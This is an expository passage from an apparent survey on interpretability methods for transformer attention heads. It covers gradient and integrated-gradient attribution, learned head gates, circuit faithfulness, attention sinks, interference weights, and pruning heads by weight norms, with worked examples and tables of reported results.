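In a model with two possible answers and a single head that puts the right answer's logit $c$ above the wrong one's, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-c})$. Ablating the head raises the loss to $\ln 2$. The table compares the true rise in nats with the gradient estimate and with a corrected version of that estimate, explained below.

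| Margin $c$ | True rise | Gradient estimate | Average of five gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.189 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.238 | 0.644 |
| 8 | 0.693 | 0.003 | 1.147 |

The gradient estimate is lowest for the head with the largest effect. With a margin of 8, the model is almost certain of the answer, so a slightly smaller margin barely changes the loss. One remedy is to use the logit difference as the score, since it is exactly proportional to the head's output in this example. But in a real transformer, later softmax and MLP layers can still saturate. In Conmy and colleagues' toy model with two redundant heads, for example, the gate score failed to identify either head because a small change to either one had no effect.

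The gate score also has the weakness of zero-ablation. In the earlier example with three heads, the gate scores of A, B and C are 0, 0.238 and 0.358, so C scores highest even though its output never varies. Subtracting each head's average output first, as mean-ablation would, reduces C's score to zero and leaves B's at 0.238.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a correction for saturation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It moves the input embeddings from the corrupted prompt to the original in $m$ equal steps and averages the gradient along the way:

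$$(a_c(x') - a_c(x)) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c$ is the component's output, $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer, and $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts. Li and Subramani use five steps. The last column of the table above applies the same rule to the invented head, assuming that its margin shrinks in proportion to the change in the input. The estimates for the heads are too high, but their order is correct.

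Li and Subramani also test relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. It changes the rules for computing gradients, for example by treating the attention weights as constants. Like pattern-preserving ablation, RelP should therefore miss most of the effect of the S-inhibition heads.

The choice between EAP-IG and RelP greatly affects which components end up in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the fraction of components in either circuit that appear in both. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

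### Learning a gate for every head

Instead of estimating the effect of a gate from its slope, one can train the gates. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, give each head a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its result just before the output projection. They freeze the model's weights and train only the gates, by minimising

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

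The first term is the loss on the task. The second uses a clipped inverse of the sigmoid function to push all gates gently towards 1 when $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 when it is negative. Without that push, a gate near 1 would be ambiguous, because the gate of a head that makes no difference could end up at any value.

Nam and colleagues first train the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that starting point they train them once with positive $\lambda$, which gives $G^+$, and once with negative $\lambda$, which gives $G^-$. They then score each head for three possible roles:

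| Role | Gate values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Both near 1 | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Both near 0 | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | $G^+$ near 1, $G^-$ near 0 | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

The method doesn't need corrupted prompts, and training the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. But setting a gate to 0 zero-ablates the head, so a head that mainly adds a constant output can count as facilitating.

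Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each fit with ten random seeds. Across the models, 52.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 in mathematics, compared with 25.6% in syntax and 27.4% in commonsense reasoning. When they switched individual gates on and off, removing heads with high facilitation scores lowered the probability of the target text, while removing irrelevant heads barely changed it.

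But the heads' roles varied a lot between seeds. In the 3-billion-parameter base model, 67.9% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one run, but only 1.5% were in all ten runs. For mathematics, the figures were 75.1% and 24.6%. Nam and colleagues conclude that different, partly overlapping sets of heads can each be enough for a task. A single run can therefore show that a set of heads works, but not that the model needs each head in it. Repeating the fit and counting how often a head is facilitating gives a much better idea of whether other heads can take its place.

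### Pruning with mean-ablation in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI also learn which parts of a model to keep, but they use mean-ablation and prune much smaller units. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit connects to few others and circuits should be easier to trace.

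They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15. Every unit gets a trainable number $\tau_i$ (unrelated to ACDC's threshold) and stays in the circuit if that number is positive. Otherwise, they fix its activation at its average over the training data. They train these numbers to minimise a combination of task loss and circuit size. Because an on-off switch has no useful gradient, the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid instead.

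The averages come from the model's general training data rather than from the task's examples, so a unit can belong to the circuit because it supplies information that all those examples share, such as the fact that a string is open.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. It uses one attention head, and within that head only one channel for queries and keys and one for values. Asking whether a whole head matters is too coarse at this scale, because a task can depend on a small part of a head while the rest is irrelevant to it.

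Mean-ablating everything outside the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and ablating only the circuits severely damaged it. Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. They found that the model computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Long lists should dilute that average, and the unpruned model failed to close long nested lists correctly. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than the ablations alone because it tests the proposed mechanism on new inputs.

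Gao and colleagues caution that mean-ablation is an imperfect test of a circuit. Their pruning also keeps a few units that barely affect the loss. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so the method is impractical for ranking the heads of a large model.

### How faithfulness depends on the test

Researchers usually check a discovered circuit by measuring its faithfulness to the whole model, but the score depends on what they ablate outside the circuit. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit leaves all the connections between the heads inside it. Ablating every edge outside the circuit is stricter, because it also cuts any of those connections that the proposed explanation doesn't use.

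Conmy and colleagues' results on the docstring task show how much this matters. A positive logit difference means the model gives the right variable name a higher logit than the wrong ones.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Heads found by hand, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Circuit found by hand, listed edges only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
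| ACDC on KL divergence, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on logit difference, $\tau = 0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The two circuits found by hand contain nearly the same heads, but cutting the unlisted connections lowers the logit difference from −0.62 to −1.6. The 34-edge ACDC circuit closely resembles the 37-edge circuit found by hand, so it succeeds if the goal is to recover known circuits, but when run on its own it gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one.

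The replacement value also matters. When the search in the last row used zeros instead of corrupted outputs, it kept 177 edges rather than 98, but the result was much worse, with a KL divergence of 3.35 and a logit difference of −2.9.

Searches that maximise the logit difference can also find circuits that score far higher than the intact model and so don't describe what it does. On IOI, such searches found circuits with logit differences above 15, several times the intact model's. The KL divergence avoids this problem because any departure from the intact model's predictions raises it.

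Conmy and colleagues also ran the searches on networks whose weights they had scrambled, which could no longer do the task. When activations were replaced with zeros, the gate score and a method that trains an on-off mask still found subgraphs that partly reproduced the original model's behaviour. A scrambled network is therefore a useful control, because a good match can come partly from the flexibility of the search.

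### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A faithful circuit might still contain components that the model needs for almost every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Four of their six tasks, including IOI, use data from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which includes corrupted versions of its prompts. Shared prompts make results easier to compare because circuit searches are very sensitive to the choice of corruption.

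For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these selections. They then measured three things on 200 new examples or on the selections themselves:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is how much more accuracy falls when one ablates the circuit than when one ablates a random set of the same size and mix of components, as a share of the original accuracy.
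- The specificity gap is how much more accuracy falls when one ablates the task's own circuit than when one ablates another task's, in percentage points.

They did this for circuits of heads and whole MLP blocks, and again for circuits of individual MLP neurons. The results below use EAP-IG. Reuse is a median and the other figures are averages.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
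| Reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Necessity, zero-ablation | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Necessity, mean-ablation | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap, zero-ablation | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity gap, mean-ablation | 1.6 | 36.1 |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples. Ablating a task's circuit hurt performance on that task, but ablating another task's circuit hurt it almost as much. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, though few neurons recurred across examples. RelP gave the same overall pattern, with a somewhat larger specificity gap for heads and MLP blocks (5.4 points).

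The main experiments used zero-ablation, so Li and Subramani repeated them, replacing each component's output with its average over the task's corrupted prompts. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. The lack of specificity is therefore not caused by replacing outputs with zeros.

These results are weaker evidence about attention heads than they seem, because the circuits contain so many MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the selection for a single example contained on average between 17 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Ablating that many would probably ruin performance on almost any task, whatever the heads in the circuit do. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Only three heads belonged to all six of Llama-3.2-3B's task circuits, and one of them mostly attends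 to the start token.

Some heads seem to be task-specific, such as the five mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. They searched only for heads and left the MLP blocks intact. To test whether a head in a discovered circuit is specific to its task, researchers can likewise ablate it, alone or with the circuit's other heads, and measure the effect on unrelated tasks.

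## Heads with large weight norms that barely affect the loss

Mean-ablating a head with a large OV norm may change the loss very little if the head's output on real text has a small norm, hardly varies or points in a direction that doesn't affect the predictions, or if another component cancels that output.

Each cause shows up in a different measurement. The four invented heads below all have an OV norm of 8. The direct change measures how replacing a head's output with its average directly affects the predictions.

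| What the head does | Output norm | Length of deviation | Direct change in predictions | Loss change under mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to a token with a near-zero value vector | 0.1 | 0.1 | Tiny | Tiny |
| Writes almost the same vector everywhere | 8 | 0.1 | Tiny | Tiny |
| Writes in a direction that doesn't affect the predictions | 8 | 8 | Tiny | Tiny |
| Writes a vector that a later component erases | 8 | 8 | Large | Tiny |

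### Attention sinks

The best-documented cause is the attention sink, a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention from many positions even though it carries little meaning. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, but it can still produce an output close to zero by attending almost entirely to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

LayerNorm gives all tokens' vectors about the same length, so a sink's value vector is short because of the direction of its input. The value matrix either shrinks inputs in that direction or maps them to a vector that cancels the value bias. The OV norm counts every direction equally, so it can be large even if the head attends mostly to the sink.

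Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a head which attends almost entirely to one token can have a small output only if that token's value is small. Measure the values after $W_O$, and let $v_s$ be the value of the sink. Suppose the head gives the sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no token's value is longer than $V_{\max}$. The other tokens together contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, so

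$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a head gives the sink 95% of its attention, its value vectors have norm at most $V_{\max} = 8$, and its outputs have norm at most 0.1. The sink's value vector can then have norm at most 0.53, because the other tokens receive too little attention to cancel a larger one.

Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head on an artificial task in which it had to leave some tokens unchanged and erase others. The head gave 99.3% of its attention to a dedicated first token at the tokens it had to leave unchanged, and 1.2% at the tokens it had to erase. After $W_O$, the first token's value had an average length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. The head needed large weights to erase tokens, but wrote almost nothing at the tokens it left unchanged.

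They then changed the sink and measured the model's mean squared error on the task:

| Change | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Block attention to the sink | 0.144 |

The last row shows that a model can depend on the sink token even though the head writes almost nothing when it attends there. Without the sink, the head has to attend to ordinary tokens and writes vectors that aren't needed for the task.

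Sinks in trained language models can behave similarly. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that setting the first token's value to zero in every head caused a negligible drop in performance. Zeroing it only in heads that gave this token more than 75% of their attention had even less effect, and sometimes improved performance slightly.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) zeroed the heads of Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B one at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Zeroing heads that gave most of their attention to the start token barely affected accuracy. Zeroing the other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

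These heads did not generally have small weights. Sok and colleagues compared the heads with the most attention to the start token with those that a weight-magnitude method would prune first, measuring overlap as the share of heads in either group that appear in both. When they pruned 12.5% of the model, the overlap was 0.13 for Gemma and 0.10 for Qwen, compared with about 0.07 for two random selections of heads. When they pruned 25%, it was 0.11 for Llama, compared with about 0.14 for random selections. Having a strong sink therefore had little to do with having small weights.

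Pruning many of these heads at once can still raise the loss considerably. When Sok and colleagues pruned 25% of Llama-3.1-8B by sink score, its average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by 0.98 nats.

### Why attention to a sink isn't enough

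A head's attention pattern doesn't show how large its output vector is. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an attention sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that, in models that process sound and images as well as text, removing heads with similar amounts of sink attention could either improve or worsen performance.

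It is therefore better to measure the output itself. Record the head's output on ordinary text, subtract the constant part $W_O\tilde b_V$ that comes from the value bias, and divide the root-mean-square length of the rest by the OV norm:

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - W_O\tilde b_V\rVert^2}}{\lVert \tilde W_{OV}\rVert_F}$$

A head that attended to one token with a random direction would have a ratio of about 1. Real heads usually have lower ratios, judging by the earlier GPT2-XL measurements, so a head's ratio should be compared with those of other heads in the same layer. An unusually low $\rho$ means that the head's weights are large but produce little output from the inputs it attends to. Besides sinks, this can happen when a head averages many different tokens and their values partly cancel. If the value bias is large, the length of the full output should also be checked,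 because near a sink the bias can cancel the rest of the output.

### How many heads have negligible outputs

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how well different measurements identify heads that a model can do without. They used six basic scores:

- the average attention to the first token
- the average entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a head concentrates on few tokens
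- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output over all tokens

Each score had a raw version and a version divided by the average for heads in the same layer, for a total of 12. The tests covered 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

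For every MMLU question, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues computed a score for each head on that input, then zeroed the heads beyond a chosen threshold. They tried seven thresholds per score, aiming to remove at most about 30% of the heads, and looked for the largest share they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The table shows this share for four of the models and the average over all 14.

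| Model | Using attention to the first token | Using the best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average of 12.2% is somewhat inflated because it uses whichever of the 11 other scores worked best for each model on the same questions. But one of them, the average output norm relative to the layer, was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selecting heads by this score allowed 11.0% of them to be zeroed, compared with 1.0% using attention to the first token.

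Measuring attention to the first token misses heads whose sink is another token. OLMo-2 models tend to use additional sink tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B often uses the second token. The threshold also depends heavily on the prompts. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the threshold for first-token attention had to be 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande (pronoun resolution) and 0.265 on PIQA (physical common sense). For the relative output norm, the three thresholds were between 0.435 and 0.473.

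Using the best score for each model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero a larger share of heads on the other two benchmarks, averaging 14.5% on WinoGrande and 21.4% on PIQA.

The zeroed heads differed from question to question, so these results don't mean that an engineer can permanently delete 12% of the heads. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a Llama 2 head that is inactive on Wikipedia text but important on computer code. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured accuracy, which can stay the same while the loss rises, and they tested only single predictions. When a model generates a long text, wrongly zeroing a head at one point could spoil all the text that follows.

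### Why output norms don't vindicate weight norms

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured each head's result $r$ before multiplication by $W_O$. They didn't want $W_O$ to influence the score, because the layer adds up its heads' contributions after this multiplication, and $W_O$ can make the contributions of two heads cancel. The choice didn't affect the ablation, since a head with $r = 0$ also contributes zero after the multiplication.

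This isn't a strong reason to measure before $W_O$. Whether two heads cancel depends on the directions of their outputs, and the length of a single head's output doesn't measure direction, before or after $W_O$. Measuring earlier also has a drawback, because rescaling the value weights can change the length of $r$ without changing what the head writes. In practice, the two versions gave similar results. On three models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero an average of 8.6% of heads using the norm of $r$ and 8.3% using the norm after $W_O$.

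Even if short outputs identify unimportant heads, small weights may not. The most successful score depends on which tokens the head attends to and how long their value vectors are, and it doesn't include $W_O$. A weight norm takes neither the attention nor the tokens into account. It is also the same for every input, so using it to choose which heads to zero would give the same heads for every question, whereas the output norm selected different heads for different inputs.

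The experiment shows that a model can often do without heads whose outputs have small norms. It doesn't show that heads whose outputs have large norms matter, and the remaining causes all involve heads of this second kind.

### Outputs that hardly vary

Some heads write a long vector that is nearly the same on every input. This can happen when every text begins with the same start token. The first position can attend only to itself, so each head's value vector for that token is the same in every text. If a head gives the token nearly all its attention, its output is nearly constant, whether the value vector is short or long.

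Comparing zero-ablation with mean-ablation exposes such a head, because only zero-ablation removes the constant. One can also measure how much of the output varies without any ablation:

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

This fraction is near 0 for a constant output and equals 1 if the average output is zero.

Fesser and colleagues found both empty and constant sinks in DINOv2-Giant, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. In the heads with empty sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth as long as an ordinary one. In the heads with constant sinks, mostly in deeper layers, it had an ordinary length, and the heads added nearly the same direction to every patch.

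They tested the two groups by replacing the sink's value and measuring how much the final representation of the patches changed. Zeroing the value had little effect in the first group and a substantial effect in the second. In the second group, replacing the value with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from another image, changed the representation much less than zeroing did. Vision transformers let positions attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, so the sink values could have varied from image to image, but they mostly didn't in the heads tested.

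Replacing the sink's value is milder than mean-ablating the head, because the amount of attention the sink receives can still vary. Suppose a head's sink has a value of length 8 after $W_O$, and the other tokens it attends to have values near zero. If the head gives the sink all of its attention at half the positions and half of its attention at the rest, its output has length 8 or 4. The mean output has length 6, so the output at every position differs from the mean by a length of 2. Later layers may use this difference, and only mean-ablating the head shows whether they do, because it removes the difference.

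A constant output might also explain an exception in Sok and colleagues' results. Some heads in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B attended strongly to the start token, and zeroing heads in those layers occasionally lowered accuracy. Mean-ablation would test this explanation, as it would for the first-layer head that Bair and colleagues found in the same model.

### Outputs in directions that don't affect the predictions

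A head's output can have a large norm and vary a lot without affecting the predictions. Head A in the earlier three-head example did this by adding the same amount to both logits. In a real model, a head could also change only the logits of tokens that are already very unlikely, or write in directions that the unembedding and the later layers' input weights shrink almost to nothing.

To measure this, one can weight a component's output by its effect on the predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study by Anthropic, define such a measure and call it effectiveness. If $a_t$ is the amount a component adds to the logit of token $t$, and $p_t$ is the model's probability for that token, then

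$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}_p(a) = \sum_t p_t\,(a_t - \bar a)^2$$

with $\bar a = \sum_t p_t a_t$. This is a second-order estimate, in nats, of the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the component. It has the same form as the curvature term in the earlier approximation of the loss change.

Weighting by probability can easily outweigh differences in size. Suppose one component adds 4 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001. Its effectiveness is $\tfrac12 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9999 \times 4^2 \approx 0.0008$ nats. Another component adds 0.4 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5. This contribution is a tenth as large, but its effectiveness is $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4^2 = 0.02$ nats, about 25 times as high.

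Turner and colleagues used the measure for single connections inside a model, but it also works for a head if $a$ is the change in the logits caused directly by the head's deviation. This version leaves out the head's influence on later layers, which the KL divergence between the intact and the mean-ablated model's predictions includes. If both numbers are close to zero, the head most likely writes in directions that don't matter.

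### Interference weights

Turner and colleagues mainly studied why large weights often do nothing useful. They trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and a residual stream 256 numbers wide, and replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, an approximation built from 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than neurons. This let them write the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. These connections are the virtual weights described earlier. There were about 331 million of them, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model.

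Training can't set each connection separately because there are far more connections than parameters. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so the direct path from the current token to the next has 16.8 million connections. These all come from two matrices with about 2.1 million entries in total, so changing entries to improve one prediction also changes many other connections. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

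They judged each connection by its effectiveness, which measures how much it changes the predictions, and its helpfulness, which measures whether it improves them. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when only that connection is removed. Many connections help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to find out which effect is larger.

For a connection that adds $w$ to the logit of token $j$ whenever its source token appears, removing it changes the loss at that position by

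$$\Delta\ell = \ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-w})\big) + \begin{cases} w & \text{if } j \text{ is the token that comes next}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $w$ is positive, the logarithm is negative. Removing the connection can therefore raise the loss only when token $j$ really does come next.

The clearest example is the token "IN". Its largest direct connection raises the logit of "utions", as if to complete a word, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. By the formula, this connection can only increase the loss. The increase is small because other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" low. If the connection added 4 to the logit and the probability were 0.0001, removing it would lower the loss by only about 0.0001 nats each time "IN" occurred. The connection's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the strongest connections from "IN", so training does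 little to remove it.

Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude. One feature responded to Chinese text, and its largest weights were useful and raised the logits of East Asian punctuation and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another feature responded mostly to the ends of French words, but its largest weights connected to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective and harmful.

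Effectiveness was a better guide than size to which connections could be removed. Removing the least effective 70% of the connections raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest connections instead raised the loss more at every level of pruning. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

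The study doesn't test whether head norms are misleading. It scores connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, while a head's norm combines a huge number of connections into one figure. But attention heads have a similar bottleneck. Each head in GPT-2 small passes everything through 64 numbers, so it can't set its effect on every pair of tokens separately. Part of its norm therefore probably comes from useless or slightly harmful connections, but how much is unknown. The study's model was also tiny and was trained without weight decay. Using weight decay might have shrunk some of the useless weights.

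### Outputs that other components cancel

A head's output can also be long, varied and capable of changing the predictions, but have no effect because a later component cancels it. Suppose the head writes a vector $v$, and a later MLP layer reads $v$ and writes $-v$. Ablating the head also stops the MLP layer from writing $-v$, so the final residual stream does not change and the head's total effect is zero, even though its direct effect is large.

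Cancellation doesn't always make a head look unimportant. If two heads in the same layer independently write $v$ and $-v$, removing one leaves the other's output uncancelled. Ablating the components separately and then together distinguishes the two cases:

| | Loss change, head ablated | Loss change, other component ablated | Loss change, both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later component erases the head's output | Small | Large | Small |
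| Another component independently writes the opposite | Large | Large | Small |

Only the first case produces a head with a large norm and a small loss change. In the second, ablating either component alone makes it look important, even though the model would do equally well with both removed.

Turner and colleagues found an example of the second kind in their small model. One feature responded to new lines in computer code. Whether it was active depended on the current token and on what the attention heads gathered from earlier tokens, even though its largest positive direct connections came from position embeddings. The feature also received position information through the heads, which nearly cancelled the direct input. Over 271 texts, when one input rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99.

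If the eraser also does other work, ablating it along with the head can raise the loss for unrelated reasons. A more precise test is to ablate only the head while holding the suspected eraser at its output from the intact run. The eraser then still writes $-v$ with no $v$ to cancel, so the predictions should change. One way to find possible erasers is to ablate the head and look for later components whose outputs change by roughly the vector that was removed.

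Ablating both the head and the second component can also raise the loss much more than the two separate ablations would suggest. The second component may then have been compensating for the missing head rather than erasing its output, in which case the head matters even though ablating it alone barely changed the loss.

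## How well weight norms rank heads across a whole model

Weight norms can rank heads mostly correctly even though some heads with large norms barely affect the loss. Most of the evidence on the overall ranking comes from pruning experiments. An engineer ranks every head by its norm, removes the lowest-ranked share all at once, and measures how much worse the model gets. If heads with small norms are dispensable, this should do much less damage than removing the same number of heads at random.

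Pruning the lowest-ranked heads shows whether the model can do without them as a group, but not whether the top head matters more than the tenth. Setting a head's weights to zero is also a form of zero-ablation, so it removes any constant output the model relies on.

### Pruning by the raw norm

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) included the simplest version of this test as a baseline in *Entropy Meets Importance*. They pruned versions of BERT-base fine-tuned for eight of the nine tasks in the GLUE language-understanding benchmark. BERT-base is an older model with 144 heads that reads text in both directions. The baseline removes the heads with the smallest weights by L2 norm, though its definition doesn't specify which matrices are included. They compared it with random removal and with removal by the gate score, the gradient-based measure from Michel and colleagues. The intact model's average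 GLUE score is 86.8.

| Heads removed | Smallest norm | Random | Lowest gate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.4 | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| 30% | 66.9 | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| 50% | 63.2 | 69.8 | 79.5 |

Removing the heads with the smallest norms did more damage than removing heads at random at every level of removal. With about 14 heads removed, random removal lowered the score by 1 point and norm-based removal lowered it by 14. The damage varied between tasks. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 60.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On the sentiment task SST-2, it fell only from 92.4% to 90.4%.

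If norms had nothing to do with importance, norm-based removal should do about as well as random removal. It did much worse, which suggests that the small-norm heads were more important than average, at least as a group. They may have been concentrated in one part of the model. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 heads, so 14 removals are enough to remove every head in a layer, while random removal spreads the removals across layers. BERT normalises the residual stream after each layer adds its output, so growth of the stream can't explain such a concentration, but norms can differ between layers for other reasons. Ranking heads within each layer would test whether concentration explains the result.

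### Scoring outliers instead of raw norms

In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) make the best case for judging heads by their weights alone. They agree that raw size is a poor signal, because it mixes the overall scale of the weights with what is specific to a head. Their score instead measures how far a head's largest rows stand out from the rest of the layer.

For each layer, they take the query, key, value and output matrices in turn and compute the length $r_i$ of every row, or of every column for the output matrix. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these lengths over all the layer's heads, the excess of a row is

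$$\mathrm{exc}(r_i) = \max\big(0,\; r_i - (\mu + z\sigma)\big)$$

with $z = 2$ by default. A head's score is the total excess of its rows in all four matrices. A head with no unusually long rows scores zero and is among the first to go. In models with grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share the excess of their key and value weights equally.

This score can rank two heads in the opposite order from raw norms. Suppose the rows of a value matrix have a mean length of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so only rows longer than 1.4 count. One head has 64 rows of length 1.1, and another has 63 rows of length 0.9 and one of length 3. The first has the larger Frobenius norm, 8.8 against 7.7, but scores 0, while the second scores 1.6. Good results for the outlier score are therefore not evidence for raw norms. The main comparison by Dewage and colleagues doesn't report results for raw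 norms alone and includes them only as part of a hybrid score.

The outlier score can also change when the head's computation does not. Rotating a head's value coordinates leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged but changes the lengths of individual rows. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns two perpendicular rows of lengths 3 and 1 into two rows of length 2.24. With a threshold of 2.5, the excess falls from 0.5 to zero, although the head's output stays the same. The score can still work in practice if training tends to leave heads in particular coordinates.

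The method ranks heads from all layers together but only partly corrects for differences in the scale of the layers' weights. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but also doubles every excess, so heads in layers with larger weights tend to score higher.

### Results of outlier scoring

Dewage and colleagues compared their score with three scores that need data. The gradient score multiplies each weight by its gradient and sums the absolute values over the head. Wanda-Head multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the input it receives. SparseGPT-Head multiplies the squared weight by an estimate of the curvature. The last two adapt methods for removing individual weights. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, for three language models without retraining. A dash marks a missing result.

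| Model | Heads removed | Outlier score | Gradient | Wanda-Head | SparseGPT-Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 12.5% | 18.5 | 28.5 | 42.5 | 257.9 |
| | 25% | 27.9 | – | 152.3 | 479.0 |
| | 50% | 152.0 | – | 406.3 | 2,034 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 12.5% | 20.4 | 11.1 | 1,608 | 142.3 |
| | 25% | 41.4 | 17.7 | – | 344.6 |
| | 50% | 7,227 | 47.9 | 20,009 | 1,870 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 22.5 | 93.6 | 107.0 | 75.3 |
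| | 25% | 121.0 | 13.3 | 472.6 | 430.8 |
| | 50% | 1,072 | 54.1 | 552.8 | 871.8 |

On OPT-6.7B, the outlier score outperformed every competing method that had a result. With 12.5% of heads removed, its loss was 0.83 nats lower than Wanda-Head's. On LLaMA-3-8B with half the heads removed, however, its loss was 5 nats higher than the gradient score's. Across the study's five models and three pruning levels, the gradient score had the lowest perplexity in eight cases and the outlier score in five, although two of those five had no gradient result for comparison.

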